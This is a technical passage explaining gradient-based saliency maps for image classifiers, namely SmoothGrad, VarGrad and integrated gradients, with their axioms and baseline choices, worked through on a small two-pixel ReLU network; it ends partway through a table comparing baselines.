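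Smilkov and colleagues also raised the possibility that the speckled map describes the network faithfully, and that scattered pixels may really be central to its decisions. Automatic differentiation makes no errors beyond rounding, which supports at least part of this view. A bright speck marks a pixel to which the score really is sensitive at that image. Even the checkerboard is a property of the function that the network computes. "Noise" in this literature therefore means variation that a researcher considers irrelevant, which depends on whether the map is meant to describe tiny changes to one image or the network's behaviour in some neighbourhood of it.

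### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, describes a neighbourhood. It works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of samples n.
2. Make n copies of the image, and add to every input value of every copy its own random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score for each copy, with one forward and one backward pass.
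4. Average the n gradients, and draw the average as a heatmap.

In symbols,

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇S(x + ε_k), where ε_k is the noise in copy k.

Smilkov and colleagues tried different noise levels on five photographs of gazelles, using Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A σ of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest values best balanced cleanness and sharpness in the map, though the ideal level varied from image to image. More samples made the map smoother, with little change beyond 50. Fifty samples require fifty backward passes, which is consistent with timings by Muzellec and colleagues, in which 100 plain gradient maps took 0.78 seconds and 100 SmoothGrad maps took 46.6 seconds.

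SmoothGrad usually adds more noise than the argument for smoothing requires. The single-pixel plot showed the gradient swinging between images that nobody could tell apart, and averaging over such images would be enough to remove those swings. The usual noise level of 10–20% has a standard deviation of 26 to 51 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, which covers the photograph in visible grain. SmoothGrad therefore also averages over images that look clearly different from the original.

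Smilkov and colleagues evaluated the maps by eye because they saw no accepted way to measure map quality. They inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad more coherent than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, meaning that its highlights stayed on the object. Guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps on some images but failed on others, especially those with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. Smilkov and colleagues also subtracted the maps for two classes in images containing both objects, and found that SmoothGrad separated the objects best. Training the network on noisy images also made the maps clearer, which is related to the effect of robust training discussed in a later section. As in the 2013 localisation test, maps do well in these comparisons if they highlight the object, whatever the classifier relies on, so the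 results are evidence about how legible the maps are.

### The gradient of a blurred score

SmoothGrad has an exact mathematical meaning, which does not depend on how the maps look. Define a blurred score as the average score over all noisy versions of the image:

S_σ(x) = ∫ S(x + ε) p(ε) dε,

where p is the probability density of the noise. This is a convolution of the score with a Gaussian, the operation that photo software uses to blur a picture, applied here to the score as a function of the pixel values. Differentiating with respect to x gives

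∇S_σ(x) = ∫ ∇S(x + ε) p(ε) dε,

and the right-hand side is the average that SmoothGrad estimates. Moving the derivative inside the integral is legitimate because a ReLU network's gradient is bounded and its kinks take up no volume, so a noisy image lands on one with probability zero. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, proved that the sample average is unbiased and converges to this value as n grows. More samples therefore bring the map closer to the gradient of S_σ, not to the gradient of S. The average is also the slope of the best linear fit to the score over the noisy images, which links it to LIME, a method covered later with the formula that these methods share.

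The two-pixel network shows what the blur does. At (1, 2), with σ = 1, the first unit receives 3 plus the noise 2ε₁ + ε₂, which has a standard deviation of √5. It is on with a probability of about 0.91. The second unit receives 1 plus ε₂ − ε₁, with a standard deviation of √2, and is on with a probability of about 0.76. In the backward pass, these probabilities take the place of the open gates:

- first pixel: 2·3·0.91 + (−1)·(−2)·0.76 ≈ 6.98
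- second pixel: 1·3·0.91 + 1·(−2)·0.76 ≈ 1.21

The plain gradient was (8, 1). Blurring lowers the score at this point from 7 to 6.88. It has a much larger effect at the border between two regions. The second pixel's plain derivative jumps from 1 to 3 between (1.99, 2) and (2.01, 2), but its blurred derivative rises only from 1.96 to 1.97.

The identity holds only if the derivatives keep their signs until they are averaged. Sarpong and Commey point out that taking absolute values first breaks it, because the average of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of the average. In the example, under the noise, both units are on with probability 0.68, only the first with 0.23, only the second with 0.08 and neither with 0.01, and the second pixel's derivative is 1, 3, −2 and 0 respectively. The signed average is 1.21, and the average of the absolute values is 1.54, which is not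 a slope of the blurred score. On a real photograph the difference can be far greater. If a pixel's derivative is positive in half of the copies and equally negative in the other half, the signed average is zero and the pixel is dark, while the average of absolute values keeps it bright. Smilkov and colleagues' formula averages signed derivatives, while Sarpong and Commey's own definition of SmoothGrad takes absolute values first.

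### Squares and variances

SmoothGrad-squared squares each entry of each copy's gradient before averaging. VarGrad, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so VarGrad equals SmoothGrad-squared minus the square of the SmoothGrad map. These names are not always used consistently. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-squared as the square of the SmoothGrad map, which ranks the pixels exactly as SmoothGrad's absolute values do and adds no information.

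| Two-pixel network at (1, 2), σ = 1 | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.98 | 1.21 |
| Average of absolute values | 6.98 | 1.54 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 52.1 | 3.09 |
| VarGrad | 3.35 | 1.63 |

VarGrad measures how much a derivative varies and ignores its average size, so it gives the first pixel a score only twice the second's, although the first has a far larger slope. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so VarGrad would give every pixel zero, whatever the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites a similar theoretical result from *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018), that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives.

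VarGrad's strong results in tests are therefore surprising. Muzellec and colleagues added pixels to an empty image in order of importance, then removed them from the full image in the same order. They scored each map by subtracting the average class probability during removal from the average during insertion. On ResNet50, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared both scored 0.36, compared with 0.23 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for the plain gradient. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar gap in retraining tests, which a later section describes. One possible reason is that a pixel on the edge of an object may push the class score up in one noisy copy and down in another, and these effects cancel in a signed average but not when they are squared first.

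### How the noise level changes the answer

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain what σ does by treating the score, as a function of pixel values, as a sum of slow and fast waves. Frequency here means how quickly the score rises and falls as a pixel gets brighter, not how fine the detail is in the picture. Differentiation multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency, so fast waves can dominate the gradient even if they hardly affect the score. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to the score of the two-pixel network would change the score by at most 0.01, but would change the first pixel's derivative by up to 10, more than its original value of 8.

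Averaging over noise has the opposite effect to differentiation and suppresses fast waves. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 would shrink this ripple by a factor of e^50, which effectively removes it, while σ = 0.001 would leave 61% of it. Since differentiation suppresses slow waves, the averaged map mainly shows a band of frequencies in between, and a larger σ moves this band towards slower waves.

Two noise levels can therefore give different maps of the same network and image, both computed correctly. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour proved that SmoothGrad-squared attributions can contradict each other in this way. They warn against adjusting σ until the map looks as expected, and suggest either choosing it by a fixed criterion or averaging the maps over a range of noise levels. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of one σ but still requires choosing the range and the weight of each level.

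The noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. For example, Gaussian noise pushes a black pixel below the minimum value half the time. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted out-of-range values in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 50 noisy copies of each and σ at 20% of the range. These values occurred in every photograph and made up 12.62% of the pixel values. More samples do not help, because the new copies contain out-of-range values just as often.

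Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each input value its own σ, in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range, so that at least 95% of the noisy values stay valid. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of about 0.22 and a fully black one gets no noise. The maps look cleaner and are sparser, meaning that they concentrate more strongly on few pixels. On the VGG16 network, their sparseness score is 0.561, against 0.542 for the plain gradient and 0.533 for SmoothGrad. Zhou and colleagues concede that such metrics assess explanations only indirectly. The adjustment also makes maps harder to compare, because the amount of blur depends on the image, so the AdaptGrad maps of two photographs are gradients of differently blurred scores. Keeping values in range also doesn't make a grainy photograph resemble the ones the network was trained on.

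A more basic objection to averaging comes from weather forecasting. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found that noise in the input of a forecasting network shifted the bright areas of the gradient map rather than changing their brightness in place. They give max-pooling as one cause. If the noise makes a neighbouring value the largest in its window, the whole derivative moves there. Averaging such maps point by point smears one sharp spot into a wide patch. Their method instead looks for a map that can be turned into each of the noisy maps by moving as little brightness as possible over short distances. They tested it on weather data, so it is unclear how much it would improve maps of photographs.

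### What smoothing costs

If SmoothGrad's map is the gradient of a blurred score, it describes a function that the classifier does not compute. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the difference in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They call the blurred function a surrogate and define the explanation gap as the squared distance between its gradient and the network's, summed over the training data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

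Many methods have no explicitly stated surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the method's map as a proxy for the gap. A map's expected frequency is its average spatial frequency, which is high for a speckled map and low for a smooth one.

They also tested how much of the speckle comes from ReLU. They trained networks of identical design, replacing ReLU with SoftPlus(z) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)), which has a curve at zero instead of a sharp corner. When β is large, SoftPlus is close to ReLU. On four image datasets, with ten training runs each, expected frequency rose on average with β. This supports the view that speckle in the plain gradient reflects the function a network has learned, because networks with sharper activations learned functions with sharper transitions.

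| Network | Plain gradient, expected frequency | SmoothGrad, expected frequency | Stand-in for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Same design with rounded ReLU (β = 0.9) | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

The frequencies are multiplied by 10,000. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the first two networks on Imagenette, a small dataset, and used versions of the others already trained on ImageNet. SmoothGrad changed the plain ReLU network's maps the most. It had little left to smooth in the rounded network, whose plain gradient was already smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network. Training a rounded network can therefore give clean maps with no gap, but it doesn't help a developer who has to explain an existing ReLU classifier, because the new network would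 be a different model.

The stand-in measure is also crude because it compares how much fine detail two maps contain, not where that detail is. Two maps with bright pixels in entirely different places can therefore have a gap of zero. The near-zero value for the vision transformer shows only that SmoothGrad barely changed the amount of fine detail in the map, and the map may still have changed in other ways.

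Muzellec and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion about smoothing. Their method, FORGrad, removes high spatial frequencies from the gradient. On ResNet50 it raised the insertion-and-removal score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, while SmoothGrad-squared stayed at 0.36 and VarGrad fell to 0.35. They chose the cut-off frequency to maximise this score, but on other images. Results hardly changed on a different test, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the network's score corresponds to their attributions. The plain gradient went from 0.40 to 0.39. The improvement on the first test may come partly from how that test works, since a smooth map leads it to remove connected patches, which can destroy an object faster than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding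 Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, also found that blurring the finished map helped some methods locate objects, and that the benefit depended heavily on the network's architecture.

The two groups disagree partly because they use different standards. Mehrpanah and colleagues compare a map with the exact gradient, so any smoothing counts as a loss. Muzellec and colleagues check what happens when whole pixels are removed, a change far too large for the exact gradient to predict reliably. In the two-pixel network, covering the second pixel causes a fall of 4, and the blurred derivative's prediction of 2.42 is closer than the plain derivative's 2. Covering the first pixel causes a fall of 8, which the plain derivative predicts exactly, while the blurred one predicts 6.98.

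## Flat scores and integrated gradients

A gradient map can leave out a feature that the classifier depends on. This happens when the feature has already raised the score as far as it can, so that slightly more or less of it makes no difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

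The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, a flattening that researchers call saturation. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so a gradient map would mark the input as unimportant, even though it is the only input and setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

SmoothGrad's averaging over noise hardly helps. With σ = 0.5, only about 2% of the noisy copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the function has a slope, so the averaged derivative is about 0.02.

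A hidden unit in an image classifier might behave like f and respond to the amount of striped texture. If a photograph shows a whole zebra, the unit has already reached its maximum, and the stripes may be dark on the map. This saturation suppresses some pixels and not others, whereas the flattening by softmax dims every pixel equally. Sundararajan and colleagues blame saturation for a map of a fireboat that highlighted irrelevant parts of the scene. One photograph is not enough to rule out other causes, such as the jumps in the gradient between regions.

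### Adding up gradients on the way to the image

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, also uses derivatives from the range in which the score is still changing. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and draw a straight line from it to the image x. With a black baseline, the points on the line are darker copies of the photograph.
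2. Compute the gradient of the score at points all along the line.
3. Average the derivatives of each pixel over the line.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the pixel's value in the image and its value in the baseline.

In symbols,

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For f, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input an attribution of 1, which is its full credit.

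That the attribution equals the rise in the output is no coincidence. Let g(α) = S(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at each point of the line, so that g(0) is the baseline's score and g(1) the image's. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) · ∂S/∂x_i

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives one integral for each pixel, and each of these is the pixel's attribution. Therefore

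Σ_i IG_i(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

This property is called completeness. It makes the attributions shares of a definite quantity, which the occlusion losses in the two-pixel network were not.

For that network, take the black baseline (0, 0) and the image (1, 2). The points on the line are (α, 2α). The second unit receives α and is on from the start, while the first receives 4α − 1 and switches on at α = 0.25. The gradient is therefore (2, −2) for the first quarter of the line and (8, 1) for the rest:

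- first pixel: 1 · (0.25·2 + 0.75·8) = 6.5
- second pixel: 2 · (0.25·(−2) + 0.75·1) = 0.5

The sum is 7, the score of the image, because the score of the baseline is 0.

The derivation needs some care with functions that have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues stated the result for continuous functions that have a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) object in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough. Their counterexample is the Cantor staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Their proof adds two conditions. The score must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and it must have a derivative at almost every point of the line itself. Networks of weighted sums, ReLUs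 and max-pooling always meet the Lipschitz condition.

Integrated gradients can be undefined when a network has kinks all along the line from the baseline to the input. For example, max(x1, x2) has a kink at every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Software still returns an answer, but the answer depends on how the function is written. If it is written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, the ReLU receives 0 all along the line, the software sets its gradient to 0, and x2 gets all the credit. Writing the same function as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives all the credit to x1 instead. Such ties could arise in a photograph with a perfectly uniform background, because neighbouring positions then send equal values to max-pooling.

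### The number of steps

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points on the line:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x_i′) · (1/m) · Σ_k ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

| Steps m | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 6.56 | 0.56 | 7.12 |
| Exact integral | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

The error in the two-pixel network comes from the border at α = 0.25. With ten steps, two of the ten points lie before the border, so the sum counts 20% of the line as lying before it instead of 25%. A deep network has many such borders.

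Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5% of the integral. For a translation network, which was more strongly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000. A map with 300 steps takes about 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. They recommend checking whether the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), and using more steps if they don't. This check catches many bad approximations but can miss some, because an attribution that is too high for one pixel can offset one that is too low for another.

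"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also recommends a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself and not just its difference from the baseline's output. The paper defines the method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, and a black image usually gets a probability near zero for any one class. Its logit may not be near zero, in which case the attributions explain only how the photograph's logit differs from the black image's.

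### Six requirements for an attribution

Sundararajan and colleagues based this method on axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have. They had looked for an experiment to rank methods but found none that could tell a bad method from a bad classifier or a flawed test. If blacking out the pixels a map ranks highest lowers the score, that may be because the network has never seen such an image. If a map marks pixels outside the object, the classifier may really use them. Their own map of a cabbage butterfly, for example, marked part of the leaf under it. One can prove whether a method satisfies an axiom without using any test images.

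The axiom Sensitivity (a) rules out the failure at x = 2. It requires that if the image and the baseline differ in only one input value and have different scores, that value receives a non-zero attribution. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom, but the plain gradient violates it.

Sensitivity (b), which other papers call the dummy axiom, requires that an input value get zero attribution if the score never depends on it. If a classifier ignores the blue channel, every attribution in that channel should be zero. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because the derivative with respect to such an input is zero all along the line. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that a well-known method does not. That method scores a feature by averaging the model's predictions over data points that share that feature's value. Their linear model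 of diabetes used only three of ten facts about each patient, but the method also gave credit to the other seven. A feature that the model ignores can receive credit if it tends to occur together with one that the model uses.

Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair as an example:

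- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two formulas agree everywhere, since both give 0 when x1 is below 1. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT and LRP, which pass modified values back through the layers, produce different attributions for the two. The argument for the axiom is that training can reach either set of weights by chance, and a user who cares about the classifier's behaviour has no reason to want two explanations of it. But a researcher studying how a particular network carries out the computation might want the explanations to differ.

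Linearity means that the attributions of a weighted sum of networks are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The two-pixel network is such a sum, 3 times its first unit minus 2 times its second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, 1.5) for the first unit and (−1, 2) for the second, so the network's attributions are 3·(1.5, 1.5) − 2·(−1, 2) = (6.5, 0.5), as before. Likewise, the map for an average of several classifiers is the average of their maps.

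Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness, the property derived above, as a stronger form of sensitivity (a). Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline, so if only one pixel differs, it receives the whole difference in score. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that completeness does not imply sensitivity (a) for attribution methods in general. For example, a method that always credits the entire difference to the top-left pixel is complete but useless, because it ignores which pixels changed.

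The last axiom, symmetry preservation, applies to two input values, x1 and x2, that can be swapped without ever changing the score. If they are equal to each other in the image and also in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. For example, with the score x1·x2, an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each value an attribution of 0.5.

### From shared costs to a straight line

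The line from the baseline to the image does not have to be straight. Any path γ(t) that starts at the baseline and ends at the image defines a path method, with the attributions

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt

Every path method is complete, by the same argument as before, but how it divides the score among the inputs depends on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the score x1·x2. The path runs through the unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with x1 on the horizontal axis. The attribution of x1 is the area under the path, and the attribution of x2 is the area above it. The two areas add up to 1, but only some paths, such as the diagonal, divide the square equally.

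Paths along the edges change one pixel at a time. In the two-pixel network, the occlusion table already contains the scores at the corners, so the shares are easy to read off:

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| First pixel, then second | 3 | 4 |
| Second pixel, then first | 8 | −1 |
| Average of the two orders | 5.5 | 1.5 |

All four rows sum to 7, and they disagree about which pixel matters more and even about whether the second pixel helped.

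Economists had met the same problem in sharing costs. Suppose several towns build a joint water supply and must divide C(x), the cost of meeting their demands x. Aumann and Shapley published a method in 1974 that increases all demands in proportion from zero to their full size, averages the marginal cost for each town along the way, and charges the town that average for every unit it uses. Replacing towns with pixels, demand with brightness, and cost with the class score gives integrated gradients with a black baseline.

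Sundararajan and colleagues used this connection to argue that their method is the natural choice. Friedman had proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded from this that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They then argued that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry. If a path raises one pixel ahead of another on some stretch, one can construct a score that treats both pixels alike and changes only on that stretch, and the path will give the two pixels unequal credit.

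Friedman's theorem allows averages of several paths as well as single paths. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over all orders of changing one pixel at a time (the last row of the table), also satisfies all six axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this and compared Shapley–Shubik with integrated gradients on the score min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x1 is always the smaller value, so the derivative is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit. Under Shapley–Shubik, whichever value changes first gets no credit, because the other is still 0 and the score stays at 0. The value that changes second raises the score to 1 and gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.5.

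Either answer can be defended. x1 limits the score, and x2 could fall from 3 to 1 without lowering it, which favours integrated gradients. But removing either input would drop the score to 0, which favours an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference somewhat subjective and chose between the methods on practical grounds. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, and following just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The edge paths also pass through images that mix pixels from the photograph with pixels from the baseline, and the network may never have seen similar images in training.

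The same score reveals a weakness of integrated gradients that they did not discuss. At (1, 1.01) the method attributes the whole score to x1, and at (1.01, 1) it attributes the whole score to x2, although the two images are nearly identical. Shapley–Shubik gives values close to 0.5 for both. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with ReLU or max functions, integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the image, so a tiny change to the image can cause a large change in the map. They also proved that this cannot happen if the network's gradient is Lipschitz continuous, as it is for many networks with smooth activation functions. Integrating along a line therefore reduces the sudden jumps of the plain gradient but does not eliminate them.

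### Repairing the uniqueness proof

Both halves of the original argument had gaps. Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs are smooth, start from zero and never fall when demand rises, and it covers only methods that never charge anyone a negative amount. These assumptions make sense for a water supply, where using more water never makes the project cheaper. But a classifier's score often falls when a pixel gets brighter, and negative attributions are normal.

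Their counterexample uses the score x1·x2, a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 0). The path raises x2 to 1, then raises x1 to 1, then lowers x2 back to 0. The attributions are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. A negative attribution for x2 makes little sense, since x2 is 0 in both the baseline and the image, but the method satisfies all four axioms that were supposed to exclude it. On a one-way path, each pixel only rises or only falls. No average of such paths could give this result, because from a baseline of zeros they never give a negative attribution when raising a pixel never lowers the score.

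To close the gap, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution may be negative if the score never falls as the inputs move from their baseline values towards their values in the image. They proved that only averages of one-way paths satisfy this axiom together with linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b). The proof adds a linear function steep enough to stop the score from ever falling, applies Friedman's theorem, and then subtracts the linear function's attributions, which linearity permits. In the two-pixel network, the steepest downward slope is −2, for the second pixel, so adding 2·x2 would be enough. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths run along kinks for a negligible part of their length. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original four axioms are satisfied only by averages of paths of any kind,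 including those that double back.

The second gap concerns symmetry. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the axiom applies only to pixels with equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. When the values differ, a method may use a bent path without violating it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a short example of such a path:

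γ_i(t) = x_i′ + (x_i − x_i′) · t^((x_i − x_i′)²)

Two pixels that start at the same value and move the same distance stay equal along this path, as symmetry requires, while pixels that move different distances rise at different rates. In the two-pixel network, the path runs through the points (t, 2t⁴) and gives attributions of about 3.67 and 3.33. Integrated gradients gave 6.5 and 0.5, so changing the path can turn a very unequal split into a nearly equal one. Lerma and Lucas, who had found a more complicated path with the same property, saw no reason to abandon the straight line, since it is the simplest choice. Simplicity is a reasonable argument for the straight line, but it is separate from the uniqueness theorem.

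An axiom about units, affine scale invariance, closes the loophole. If a model takes a temperature as input, the attribution should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit, as long as the model and the baseline are converted too. The published version of *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) shows how this forces the path to be straight. Every pixel can be rescaled so that its baseline value becomes 0 and its value in the image becomes 1. Since all pixels then have the same values at both ends, symmetry requires them to rise in step, which makes the path a straight line. Undoing the rescaling stretches the path but keeps it straight.

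The axiom also has a practical benefit for images, because rescaling the colour channels in preprocessing changes the plain gradient but not integrated gradients, provided the baseline is preprocessed the same way.

This theorem compares integrated gradients only with other methods that use a single one-way path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved three more that start from a wider class of methods:

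| Methods compared | Assumptions that single out integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Single one-way paths | symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity, and non-decreasing positivity for ReLU networks |
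| All methods with a baseline, for very smooth (analytic) functions only | a rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Proportionality requires that, when the baseline is zero and the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input gets credit in proportion to its value. For example, the score ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) is 1 at (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the two inputs 0.25 and 0.75, while Shapley–Shubik gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier published a uniqueness claim based on proportionality, but it relied on cost-sharing results in the same way as the 2017 argument and needed the same repair.

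Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the derivative for one input is never larger than the derivative for another anywhere between the baseline and the image, the first input's attribution divided by its change from the baseline must not be larger than the second's. This applies even when the two derivatives belong to different scores.

Suppose the score is x1¹⁰⁰·x2, the baseline is zero and both inputs equal 2. Integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of the credit because x1 makes up 100 of the product's 101 factors, while Shapley–Shubik gives each input half. The continuity condition extends integrated gradients' rule for products of powers to any analytic function, since a Taylor approximation is a sum of such products. ReLU networks are not analytic, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved that replacing each ReLU with an ever sharper SoftPlus gives attributions that converge to those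 of the original network, as long as most of the line from the baseline to the input lies off the kinks.

### What the axioms leave open

In each row of the table, Shapley–Shubik satisfies every assumption except one: the restriction to a single path in the first row, proportionality in the second, symmetric monotonicity in the third and the rule for powers in the fourth. Someone who thinks that min(x1, x2) should give equal credit to both inputs has a reason to reject these assumptions, which the theorems do not refute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a model. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and suggest using their axioms to decide when integrated gradients is suitable. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the choice between methods as a choice between axioms.

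Uniqueness also depends on what the axioms take as given. Sundararajan and Najmi make this point about the Shapley value, which game theorists had proved to be the only method with certain properties. Researchers have applied it to models in many ways that differ in how they represent a missing feature. These give very different attributions, although the same theorem applies to each. For integrated gradients, the axioms take the baseline as given. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, the input x = 2 to the saturating function f gets no credit, because f(2) and f(1) are both 1. The saturated feature disappears from the map again, even though the method still satisfies every axiom.

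Completeness also limits what a map can show. In the example of min(x1, x2), removing either input loses the whole score, but the two inputs cannot both be assigned the whole score because their numbers must add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not describe interactions between inputs. None of the axioms concerns how people use a map, so a map can satisfy all of them and still be too speckled to read, or fail to help a developer predict what the classifier will do with the next photograph.

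Evidence that the maps are useful has to come from using them. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. In the retinal scan they show, the attributions lay on the lesions, positive at the edges and negative inside. This is encouraging, but it is one scan, and it shows more directly that the map agrees with doctors than that it agrees with the network. A network for predicting the activity of molecules provided a better test. Several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. This led the researchers to a real defect in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms and so could not distinguish those atoms. The plain gradient would probably have led them there too, since a network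 that treats two atoms identically has the same derivatives for both.

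## Choosing the baseline and the path

Integrated gradients requires choosing a baseline image and a path from it to the photograph. The usual choices are a black image and a straight line. Other choices produce different maps for the same network and photograph, and can turn a positive attribution negative.

### Why black objects disappear

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average derivative by x_i − x_i′, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the score depends on it. With a black baseline, this happens to every black pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a map for "killer whale" that leaves out the black parts of the whale.

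In the two-pixel network, take the baseline (0, 2), in which the second pixel already has its final value. The points on the line to (1, 2) are (α, 2). Both units are on all the way, so the gradient is always (8, 1):

- first pixel: (1 − 0) · 8 = 8
- second pixel: (2 − 2) · 1 = 0

The sum is 8 because the score rises from −1 to 7. The second pixel gets nothing, although its derivative is 1. With the baseline (1, 0), the first pixel gets nothing and the second gets 4.

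Features that match the baseline get zero attribution because the baseline represents absence, and an absent feature should get no credit. But a classifier can use black as evidence, and a black baseline gives black pixels no credit even then. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a patient's blood sugar of zero would get no attribution, even though that level would be fatal.

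### What each baseline is a comparison with

Other baselines allow black pixels to receive nonzero attribution, but they also change what the attributions measure. Suppose brightness in the two-pixel network runs from 0 to 3. The image is still (1, 2), with a score of 7.

| Baseline | Question that the map answers | Baseline score | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | What did the light in each pixel add? | 0 | (6.5, 0.5) |
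| White (3, 3) | What did the darkness in each pixel add? | 24 | (−16, −1) |
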